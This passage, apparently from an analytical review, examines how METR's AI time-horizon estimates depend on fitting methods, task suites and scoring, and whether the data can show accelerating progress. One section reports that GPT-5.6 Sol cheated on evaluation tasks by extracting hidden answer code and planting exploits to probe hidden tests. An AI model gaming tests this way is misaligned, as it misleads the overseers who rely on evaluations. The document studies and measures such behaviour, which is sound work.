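This error was length-dependent but small. METR found that correcting it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Horizons would double nearly eight times between January 2024 and November 2025 at a rate of one doubling every 89 days. Removing a third of a doubling from the end would lengthen the average doubling time by about four days.

Even in the corrected model, a few failures on very short tasks can lengthen the estimated horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so the failures can flatten the whole curve and push the 50% point outwards. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although no result got worse.

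In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon, because a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and the bottom separately.

Claude Opus 4.6's curve was unusually flat. Its 50% horizon was about 10 times its 80% horizon, compared with about 4 to 5.5 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5. This alone is reason to suspect that the 12-hour estimate is too high.

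METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. One caps every model's chance of success at 99.5%, so an odd failure on an easy task distorts the fit less. Others use curves with a different shape, or smooth the observed success rates without assuming any formula. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the estimates for most models further from the ceiling varied less. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic model with a single slope for all AIs predicted best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each one adds more noise than information.

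The table shows what several of METR's analyses give for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all AIs | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

About 85% of the tasks in METR's suite are private, meaning that METR has not published their instructions or solutions. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' horizons by no more than 5–10%. Leaving them out matters for Claude Opus 4.6 because they include RE-Bench, where it did far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. On one RE-Bench task, the success rate rose from zero to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

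All five figures lie within the published interval, but the four alternatives are all below the headline estimate. The same changes to the analysis usually move older horizons less, so they mainly lower the most recent end of the trend line. Reasonable changes to the analysis therefore weaken the case for an upward bend in early 2026.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring is another source of uncertainty when a model exploits flaws in the tasks. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The model's estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

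| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or over 16 months of progress at 110 days per doubling. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, may be too harsh, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and excluding them removes all the data for several long tasks that would have been most informative.

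METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, GPT-5.6 Sol can't serve as independent evidence about it, though this may be a sensible way to judge the risk from one model.

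If newer models cheat more than older ones, the way cheating is scored mainly affects the most recent horizon estimates. The newer models also have the longest horizons, so the resulting error depends on horizon length. Counting cheating as success could create an upward bend in the trend, and counting it as failure could hide a real one.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Growth can also look uneven because of the uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found. The baseline in their analysis of October 2026 was the logistic model with one slope for all AIs:

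log-odds of success = α − β × log₂ t

Here α is the AI's ability, and β is the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian's first new model replaces log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a smooth curve that never falls but can be steeper in some places than in others. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one for each AI, and they did not beat the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian estimate a single f from the results of all 26 AIs, so f describes how human time converts into difficulty for AIs in general.

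Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly and tasks from one family tend to resemble each other. It allows for correlation between repeated attempts at the same task as well. An AI's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at the same task therefore provide much less information than eight independent results would.

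To check that the extra flexibility did more than fit noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They used four scores, two for the predicted probabilities as a whole and two for the 50% and 80% horizons, with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new models had better average scores than the baseline in all 12 comparisons. Much of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the three models give nearly the same curve, so the method makes little difference for 2026.

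The improvement comes from task lengths between 2 and 30 minutes, where f is nearly flat. Under the first new model, an AI's 50% horizon H is the task length at which f(log₂ H) = α/β. Where f rises slowly, a small gain in ability produces a large increase in H. If f rose only a quarter as steeply there as elsewhere, an AI whose ability improved at a steady rate would go from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one in a quarter of the usual time.

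The best models crossed most of this stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so the shape of f could suggest that progress in 2024 looked faster than it was. Nguyen and Fithian do not discuss the pace of 2024, and they write that they do not challenge the exponential growth on METR's chart.

Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results makes the uneven scale a poor explanation for the faster growth that METR measured from 2024 onwards. After they rescaled the AIs' estimated abilities to the units of METR's chart, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. The horizons from their own model matched less closely. They think this is because METR's method uses an AI's results on every task, from a few seconds to 30 hours long, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on the AI's horizon. An AI that crossed that stretch without gaining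 much ability would jump on a chart of Nguyen and Fithian's horizons but hardly move on METR's.

The match between ability and METR's horizons is a coincidence that may not last. It depends on f, the relation between human time and difficulty, being roughly a straight line, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay that way beyond 30 hours. Past that point, horizons could rise sharply if difficulty increases slowly with human time, or stall if it increases steeply, even while ability improves at its usual rate.

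## Can the data tell the curves apart?

Readers can recalculate the doubling times between successive models from their release dates and horizons. The number of doublings between horizons H₁ and H₂ is log₂(H₂/H₁). GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 4.1 times in 713 days, or once every 174 days on average.

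| From | To | Days | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 4.10 | 174 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 51 | 1.01 | 50 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 113 | 0.82 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 0.58 | 188 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 1.17 | 63 |

The last doubling time compares estimates from two versions of the method. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is from METR's January data, before the March 2026 correction, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is from after it. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by 10%, the last doubling time would be 55 days.

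The steps are unreliable partly because neighbouring rows share a model. If the estimate of o3's horizon is too high, the doubling time before it comes out too short and the one after it too long. Lowering o3's horizon from 121 minutes to 100, well inside its interval of 74 to 201, changes these doubling times from 50 and 137 days to 69 and 103.

The error in each step from one model to the next is also as large as the step itself. METR's intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each extend about one doubling in either direction. If the two errors were independent, the step between the models would be 0.58 doublings plus or minus 1.4, a range that includes no progress. Both models attempted the same tasks, so some of the error cancels. But even if the uncertainty were a third as large, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 100 days to more than two years.

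### Moss's four curves

Fitting all the task results at once uses the data better than comparing pairs. Moss does this in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* with an item response model, a standard tool for scoring exams. Each AI has an ability θ. Each task has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones:

P(success) = σ(a × (θ − b))

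A task's difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, with random variation among tasks of the same length. METR estimates a horizon for each AI and then fits a trend line to the horizons. Moss estimates everything together, with ability as a function of release date. If ability rises linearly with release date, the horizon grows exponentially.

Moss fitted four functions to the TH1.1 data. The table gives the average date when each function reaches each of two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets. Moss connects the longer horizon, 125 years, with the AI Futures Project's forecast of an automated coder.

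| Ability over time | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

These dates are later than those from simply extending METR's horizons, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the dates. The linear and quadratic curves reach a one-month horizon ten months apart and a 125-year horizon two and a half years apart. The saturating curve levels off before reaching either horizon.

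Moss compared the fits using a leave-one-out score, which measures how much probability a curve assigns to results left out of the fit. The four scores differed by at most about six points. The Brier scores, which average the squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, were nearly identical.

The four curves tie partly because the data contain little information about the shape of growth. The suite produces thousands of results, but most of that information is used to estimate each task's difficulty and each AI's ability. That leaves only a dozen or so abilities to compare with release dates. The test also leaves out only single results, so it measures how well a curve fills gaps within the observed period, where all four curves are close together.

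The forecasts depend on a choice the data barely constrain, so Moss concludes, "Your priors rule here." A prior is what a forecaster believes before seeing the data. Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date, and the estimated date hardly moved from the prior. The data do carry some information, though. The power law allows growth slower or faster than exponential, and its fitted exponent left little room for slower growth.

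TH1.1 only covers models since 2023. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, replied that METR has time horizons back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss's update added GPT-5.2 to the main analysis and included a second analysis that merges the TH1 and TH1.1 data. The four curves' scores were even closer in the merged analysis, within about three points. However, the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet create a visible kink in the trend, which is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. The update did not separate the four curves, and Moss did not test the obvious fifth candidate, a line with a break in it.

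### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss's other claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, has held up less well. It depends on which of two definitions of the horizon is used. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a random task of that length, which may be much harder than average. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR estimates 15 minutes.

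Moss first assumed that METR calculates the typical version. Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, pointed out that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, easy and hard, so its version is closer to the marginal one. Moss accepted the correction. Barry's Bayesian model also uses the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's. Barry suspects that Moss's horizons are so short because Moss's analysis treats noise in expert time estimates as real variation in difficulty. A tenfold overestimate therefore looks doubtful.

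The choice of definition also changes the forecast dates, though it doesn't help to choose between the curves. If growth is exponential, the dates move by more than the year or so that Moss mentions. Horizons of 21 and 0.8 minutes are 4.7 doublings apart, or 20 months at Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months. The linear forecast for a one-month 80% horizon slips by the same amount, from February 2029 to October 2030. The quadratic forecast slips by only 11 months.

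### Curves that later models have tested

Extreme curves are easier to test because their predictions soon fail. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, one LessWrong user fitted hyperbolas of the form H = A/(T − t)^k to METR's data. The horizon H becomes infinite at time T. Each k corresponds to one value of r, the ratio between successive doubling times.

| k | Equivalent r | Date of infinite horizon |
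|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 11 December 2027 |

The first date passed before Claude Opus 4.5 came out, with a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. The second passed before METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an uncertain but finite horizon under METR's standard rule.

The curve with k = 3 fit the measurements for much longer. If it is drawn through GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes, it gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 10 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21 for Claude Mythos Preview, all compatible with METR's measurements. By early September 2026 it gives nearly 600 hours. If horizons had grown that long, the average doubling time should have been far below the 110 days that Kinniment and colleagues reportedly found in November. So a badly wrong curve can match every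 new model for eight months and fail only in the last few months before its limit.

The original case for the hyperbola also contained a mistake. The user fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in the horizons. A fit to logarithms gives the same weight to a 20% miss on a one-minute horizon and on a two-hour one, so it does badly when judged by errors in minutes. When both curves were fitted the same way, the exponential had smaller errors than the k = 2 hyperbola on either scale, and the user accepted the correction.

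Raising k can always postpone the infinite horizon. But if the doubling time at the start stays fixed, the curve also becomes straighter on a logarithmic chart:

(1 − t/(kτ))^(−k) → e^(t/τ) as k grows

The user's errors kept falling until k reached 40, which corresponds to r = 0.98 and is hard to tell from an exponential. We also can't infer much about milder acceleration from evidence against these early dates. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasises that milder acceleration need not lead to infinity.

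*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) runs a similar test on an S-curve, which eventually levels off. It fits the curve to METR's data, places the inflection point on 6 June 2025, and argues that a plateau has about as much support as exponential growth. *Position*, the version for the machine learning conference ICML, adds a model that separates base capabilities from reasoning capabilities.

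A symmetric S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The record horizon rose from about two hours to three and a half between April and August 2025. If the horizon itself follows an S-curve with its inflection point in that period, the ceiling should be between about four and seven hours, and Mythos was above that ten months later. An S-curve in the logarithm of the horizon would slow down more gently, and the 2026 measurements can't rule out a later slowdown of this kind.

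### Step change or smooth acceleration

With the extremes ruled out, the main question is whether the doubling time dropped once or has been shrinking gradually. The years before 2025 fit both. The time horizon took 23.4 months to grow from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour. A constant doubling time of four months would make that gap only 16.4 months. A single drop from seven months to four in July 2024 would make it 23.4 months, exactly as observed. If each doubling instead takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (r = 0.9), and the first doubling after Claude 3.7 Sonnet takes four months, the gap would be 21.6 months.

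That match is worth little, because the date was chosen to produce it. A line with more adjustable parts always fits at least as well as a simpler one, so a fair comparison has to charge for them. One common charge is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For n observations and p parameters it is

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n

where RSS is the sum of squared errors, and the lowest BIC wins. METR's TH1.1 trend since 2019 uses 11 record models. With 11 points, a quadratic has one parameter more than a straight line and must cut the squared error by at least 20% to win. A kink has two more, its date and the new slope, and must cut it by 35%. If the horizon also jumps at the break, the required cut is 48%.

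A test will also find too many breaks if it treats the break date as fixed in advance when it was chosen after looking at the chart, because random scatter will make some date look like a turning point. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems judge research experiments, addresses this with a method called a Chow scan. The scan tries a break at every model's release date that leaves at least three models on each side, calculates an F-statistic for each break's improvement over a single line, and keeps the largest. A bootstrap then estimates how often chance would produce a maximum that high.

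For one of the benchmark's two trends, the F statistic was largest in December 2025, at 7.2. That would give a p-value of about 0.016 if an analyst with a dozen models had chosen the date beforehand, which most people would call significant. But the bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.12, and the researchers kept the single line.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a different safeguard. It combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and tests its search for breaks on synthetic data, with a doubling of the pace as the threshold for an acceleration. In the real data, the search placed the break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 points a year, a factor of 1.95 and just short of the threshold. The date agrees with METR's horizons, which makes it somewhat less likely that the break is noise from one task suite.

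The forum post *METR Time Horizons* also interprets the horizon data as a step, with growth rising from about threefold per year before 2024 to tenfold per year since. This means the doubling time fell from 230 days to 110. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November figure, also 110 days, does not show a slowdown yet.

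A second step may already have happened. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the figure doesn't translate directly into time horizons. But two steps in about two years would considerably weaken the single-step account. Repeated steps are hard to distinguish from a smooth curve and lead to much the same forecasts.

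### Predicting later models from earlier ones

Predicting models left out of the fit is a stricter test than matching those in it, because a curve fitted to noise usually predicts badly. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted an exponential to the record-setting models in METR's data from before the first coding agents of February 2025, then compared its predictions with the eight that came later. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, by a median factor of 3.6, or nearly two doublings.

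If each model independently had an even chance of landing above the line, all eight would do so only once in 256 cases. The real probability is higher, because one error in the slope of the early line would push every later model to the same side. The result is still good evidence that the old trend was too slow. It doesn't show whether the growth rate rose in a step or accelerated gradually, since either would put the later models above the line. On the logarithmic chart, the gap would grow at a constant rate after a step and at an increasing rate during a gradual acceleration.

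Malo and colleagues leave models with horizons above 16 hours out of their forecasts, as METR does. They estimate a doubling time since 2023 of 129 days, with an interval of 102 to 154 days. The 16-hour cutoff makes sense, but it removes the highest points at the right-hand end of the chart, which are the most likely to show an upward bend.

Epoch AI ran the most direct comparison of the curves in April 2026. It tested eight, including a straight line, a line with one break, a quadratic, a power law and a hyperbola, on the logarithm of METR's time horizons and on three other measures. Epoch fitted each curve to the earliest models (those up to January 2024 in METR's data), predicted the results for all later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the next six months.

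A single straight line fit less well than the best alternative on METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit overall was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark, showed no acceleration.

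The win for the two lines favours a step change around o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but the margin was small. Epoch AI repeated the ranking with single observations removed and counted a curve among the best if it beat the leader in at least 5% of the repeats. Several accelerating curves qualified on each measure, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The two lines also benefited from hindsight, because a forecaster in January 2024 would not have known to sort models by whether they reason. A smooth curve did nearly as well without that information.

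### How long detection takes

If the first doubling takes four months, the time horizon with r = 0.9 is about 1.3 times as long as under exponential growth after 12 months, 2.3 times after 18 and 6.5 times after 24.

With METR's usual error of about a factor of two in either direction, a single model's time horizon would be enough to distinguish the curves after about 18 months. With an error as large as the upper side of Claude Opus 4.6's interval, it would take nearly two years.

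Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes the analyst knows the exponential in advance. In practice, the analyst fits a line to the same models, which makes the line steeper. The next table assumes a new record model every three months, growth that really follows r = 0.9, and independent errors in the horizons with a standard error of half a doubling, which corresponds to an interval of a factor of two each way. The fourth column shows the largest gap between the best-fitting straight line and the true curve. The last column shows the chance that a 5% significance test designed for exactly this shape of bend would detect it.

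| Months | Horizon with r = 0.9 | Ratio to the original exponential | Largest miss of the refitted line | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 hours | 1.3 | 1.06 | 6% |
| 18 | 51 hours | 2.3 | 1.2 | 14% |
| 24 | 415 hours | 6.5 | 1.6 | 57% |
| 30 | 9,100 hours | 50 | 3.0 | over 99% |

After a year, the test's chance of detecting the bend is barely above its 5% false alarm rate. After two years, the true horizon is more than six times what the original exponential predicted, but a refitted line still comes within a factor of 1.6 of every model. The bend becomes obvious only between months 24 and 30.

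By then no existing suite could measure the horizon. TH1.1 gives reliable measurements only up to 16 hours, which the accelerating curve passes after just under 14 months and the exponential after 16 months. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated, a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a one-hour horizon.

Claude Mythos Preview arrived 13.4 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For that date, the accelerating curve gives a time horizon of 14.6 hours, and an exponential with a four-month doubling time gives 10.2 hours. METR's lower limit of 16 hours seems to favour the accelerating curve over that exponential, but an exponential with a doubling time of three and a half months gives 14.2 hours, almost the same as the accelerating curve.

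More precise estimates would help more than a few extra months of data. If the standard error fell to a quarter of a doubling, the chance of detection at 24 months would rise from 57% to about 99%, though at 18 months it would still be only 40%.

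## Could the choice of tasks create or hide an acceleration?

The curve comparisons so far take METR's tasks as given. Different tasks would have produced different horizons and, if the difference depended on task length, a differently shaped curve. METR has changed its suite twice since March 2025, which gives some idea of how large this effect can be.

### What the suites contain

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no benchmark in 2025 had questions both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR therefore combined the one-step tasks and RE-Bench with 97 tasks from HCAST. Because the kind of task changes as the trend line rises, a change in slope near a switch between task sets could come from the tasks themselves. The lower switch is at about a minute. GPT-4's time horizon was already longer than that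 in March 2023, so this switch can't explain why growth sped up a year later.

For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 of the rest. The new tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. Most of the tasks METR removed or revised had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
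|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Models with a horizon estimate | 33 | 14 |

Although the suite gained 17 long tasks, the number with measured human times fell by one.

### How a few tasks can bend the trend

A model's horizon depends most on tasks of about that length, which it sometimes completes and sometimes fails. During 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, counts only 14 tasks in that range in TH1.

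A fitted logistic curve predicts the same total number of successes as the model actually had, so an extra success shifts the curve toward longer tasks. Fourteen tasks over two doublings of task length is seven per doubling. If the tasks are evenly spaced and the slope is fixed, each extra success moves the curve by about a seventh of a doubling. That adds 10% to the horizon, or 16 days of progress at 110 days per doubling. A model that happens to succeed on four more of these tasks gains about two months.

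Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how uneven such a small group can be. The model succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that were one to two hours long and none of those that were two to four. METR's curve had to fit both results and put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes, just below a range where the model succeeded more than half the time. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests that involve breaking into a system to find hidden text. The post's author suspects that Anthropic avoided training its models on such work because it can be dangerous.

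A small group of tasks is likely to be unrepresentative, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Human time accounts for 83% of the variation in average success across TH1, but when a reader of the post removed the one-step tasks, the share fell to 51%. The relationship hardly changed, with success falling by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of length, compared with 7.2 in the full suite. A METR researcher replied that any correlation weakens when the lengths cover a narrower range, and that METR had added the one-step tasks partly to widen it. That is a fair defence of the method, but among the tasks that matter for recent models, about half the variation still comes from something other than length.

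Suppose that horizons really double every four months, but that tasks listed at two to eight hours are only as hard as ordinary tasks of two to four hours. The measured horizon would then rise from two hours to eight in four months, and the doubling time would seem to have halved to two months. If longer tasks are of ordinary difficulty, the horizon would then stall at eight hours for the next four months. METR's fitted curve would smooth out much of this because it uses tasks of every length, but anyone who looked at the chart during the spurt would see an acceleration. Unusually hard tasks could instead hide a real acceleration. A lasting upward bend would take a bigger coincidence, because tasks would have to become steadily easier for their length all the way up the scale.

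Something like a spurt may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Another reader of the post compared its success rates by eye with the earlier trend for each range of task lengths. The model was about a month ahead of the trend on tasks of two to four hours, on trend at four to eight hours, and three months ahead at eight to sixteen. The reader thought it was one or two months ahead overall, while its time horizon was four and a half months ahead.

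### The same models on two suites

When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, it estimated the horizons of the same models on both task suites, which makes the change a natural experiment. The table shows these horizons in minutes.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
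| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

In the update, older models' horizons fell and recent models' horizons rose, which made the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. *METR Time Horizons* treated the faster estimates as the most relevant news in the update.

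METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, and most of the drop seems to come from lower horizon estimates for the 2024 models. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes on TH1 and about 5 on TH1.1. A straight line from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 113 days with the old horizons and 93 with the new ones, close to METR's two figures. More than four-fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4o's lower horizon.

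Besides changing the tasks, METR moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Either change alone lowers GPT-4o's horizon to about 6 minutes. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them. Across all the models, though, METR attributes most of the changes in horizon to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

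The revision also turned an apparent acceleration at the end of 2025 into an apparent slowdown. On TH1, the doubling time fell from 204 days between o3 and GPT-5 to 102 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On TH1.1, it rose from 137 days to 188 over the same intervals. Doubling times between individual models are noisy on either suite.

METR concluded that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity, which has its own trend. This can happen because METR had no rigid rule for selecting tasks. The revision convinced METR that it is important to define which tasks a suite should represent, but it still considers TH1.1 the better suite overall.

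METR's new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 lies within the interval it gave for the old one. That interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but TH1.1 kept 155 of TH1's 170 tasks, about a third of them in revised form. The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a completely new set could have shifted the trend further.

### Training on similar work

Developers can also affect the trend by training models on work that resembles the suite. The published description of HCAST lists its tasks by length, and according to *How to game the METR plot*, most of those between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. A company could generate practice problems of these kinds or buy them from data suppliers, and training on them would raise the horizon whether or not the company was aiming at METR's chart. The post does not accuse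 anyone of aiming at the chart. Companies probably have other reasons to want these skills, and OpenAI has said that it targets them in its Codex programming models.

Such training could create a false acceleration only if its benefit grew, for example because companies began to train much more heavily on these tasks in 2024. Between January 2024 and the release of Claude Opus 4.5, horizons would have doubled about 3.5 times at the old pace of one doubling every 196 days, and 6.4 times at the pace of one every 109 days that METR measured on TH1. To explain the whole speed-up, training on similar work would have had to multiply horizons by seven beyond the old trend in less than two years, or by nearly 20 if the 89-day doubling time from TH1.1 is right.

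Leaked solutions are unlikely to explain an acceleration, since leaving out METR's public tasks barely changes most models' horizons. Training on similar problems is harder to rule out, because it would improve results on the private tasks too. Models trained this way would really be better at this kind of work, but forecasters could not assume that they had improved as fast at anything else.

### Does the method produce the exponential?

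The post also argues that the straight line on METR's chart follows almost automatically from the method. Its author recalculated each model's horizon from its overall score, ignoring which tasks it had solved and using the same slope for every model, and still found an exponential trend.

This works because of how METR's tasks are spaced. If a suite has n tasks for every doubling of length, a model whose horizon doubles solves about n more of them. With S for the number of tasks solved, and S₀ for the number solved by a model with horizon h₀, the horizon is roughly

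h = h₀ × 2^((S − S₀)/n)

so scores that rise by a fixed number of tasks per month give a horizon that grows exponentially. One commenter gives overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. A chart of those scores would show modest progress in 2025, while METR's chart shows the horizon tripling.

A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that the logistic curve does not cause the exponential trend. When the researcher replaced it with a crude straight line, in which success falls by a fixed amount per doubling of task length, the horizons still grew exponentially, although the line fit some models badly. Another reader estimated the success rate around each task length separately, without assuming any overall curve, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The researcher thinks the trend is exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a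 logarithmic scale of length and models' scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. The post's author came to agree that the choice of curve doesn't matter much, and considers the overlap with developers' priorities a more serious problem.

METR chose the spacing of the tasks, but the steady rise in scores is an observation. If scores had stalled for six months, the horizon would have stalled too. An acceleration in the trend is harder to interpret, because it would also appear if the longer tasks were less difficult than their length suggests.

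*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this doubt to every measure of AI. Deciding whether ability is growing exponentially requires a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius for temperature. The essay argues that no such scale exists for AI, and that a small gain in a benchmark score can be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Time horizons are measured in human time, which is a meaningful unit, so we can ask whether they are accelerating on a given pool of tasks. But an accelerating horizon would not by itself show that ability is accelerating.

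### Tasks with checkable answers

METR's tasks overlap with developers' training for a technical reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, something checks each attempt, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. Checking is quick and easy in programming and mathematics, where a program can run tests or compare a final answer with the right one. It is expensive or slow when a person has to judge the result, and slower still when nobody knows for months whether a decision was good.

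METR, too, needs tasks that are easy to check, because an evaluation takes about a thousand runs per model, six for each task. It scores these runs automatically. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria, so that people and agents can attempt them on equal terms. These requirements select the kind of work for which reinforcement learning is most effective. Naam calls this a selection bias towards "cut and dry" tasks, even within computer science.

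If this training drove the 2024 speed-up, growth on checkable tasks may have accelerated much more than growth on other work. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own results. The three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have explicitly tried to improve. It found no acceleration on the other measure, which comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that set-up, which fits the explanation, although Epoch had little early data for this measure.

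*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* argues that the most important question about a month-long task is whether it has a "test oracle", a reliable way to check the answer. The reviewer expects models to succeed half the time within five years on month-long tasks that have one. Real software work often doesn't, people may disagree about what counts as correct, and some mistakes have consequences.

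### Messier tasks and stricter scoring

METR's original paper lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, several of which Witkin quotes. Programs score every task, which restricts the form of the answers and leaves less room for judgement. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

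To see whether such differences matter, METR rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task has a limited resource or requires real-time coordination. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Agents did worse on messy tasks than their length would predict. Witkin emphasises that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

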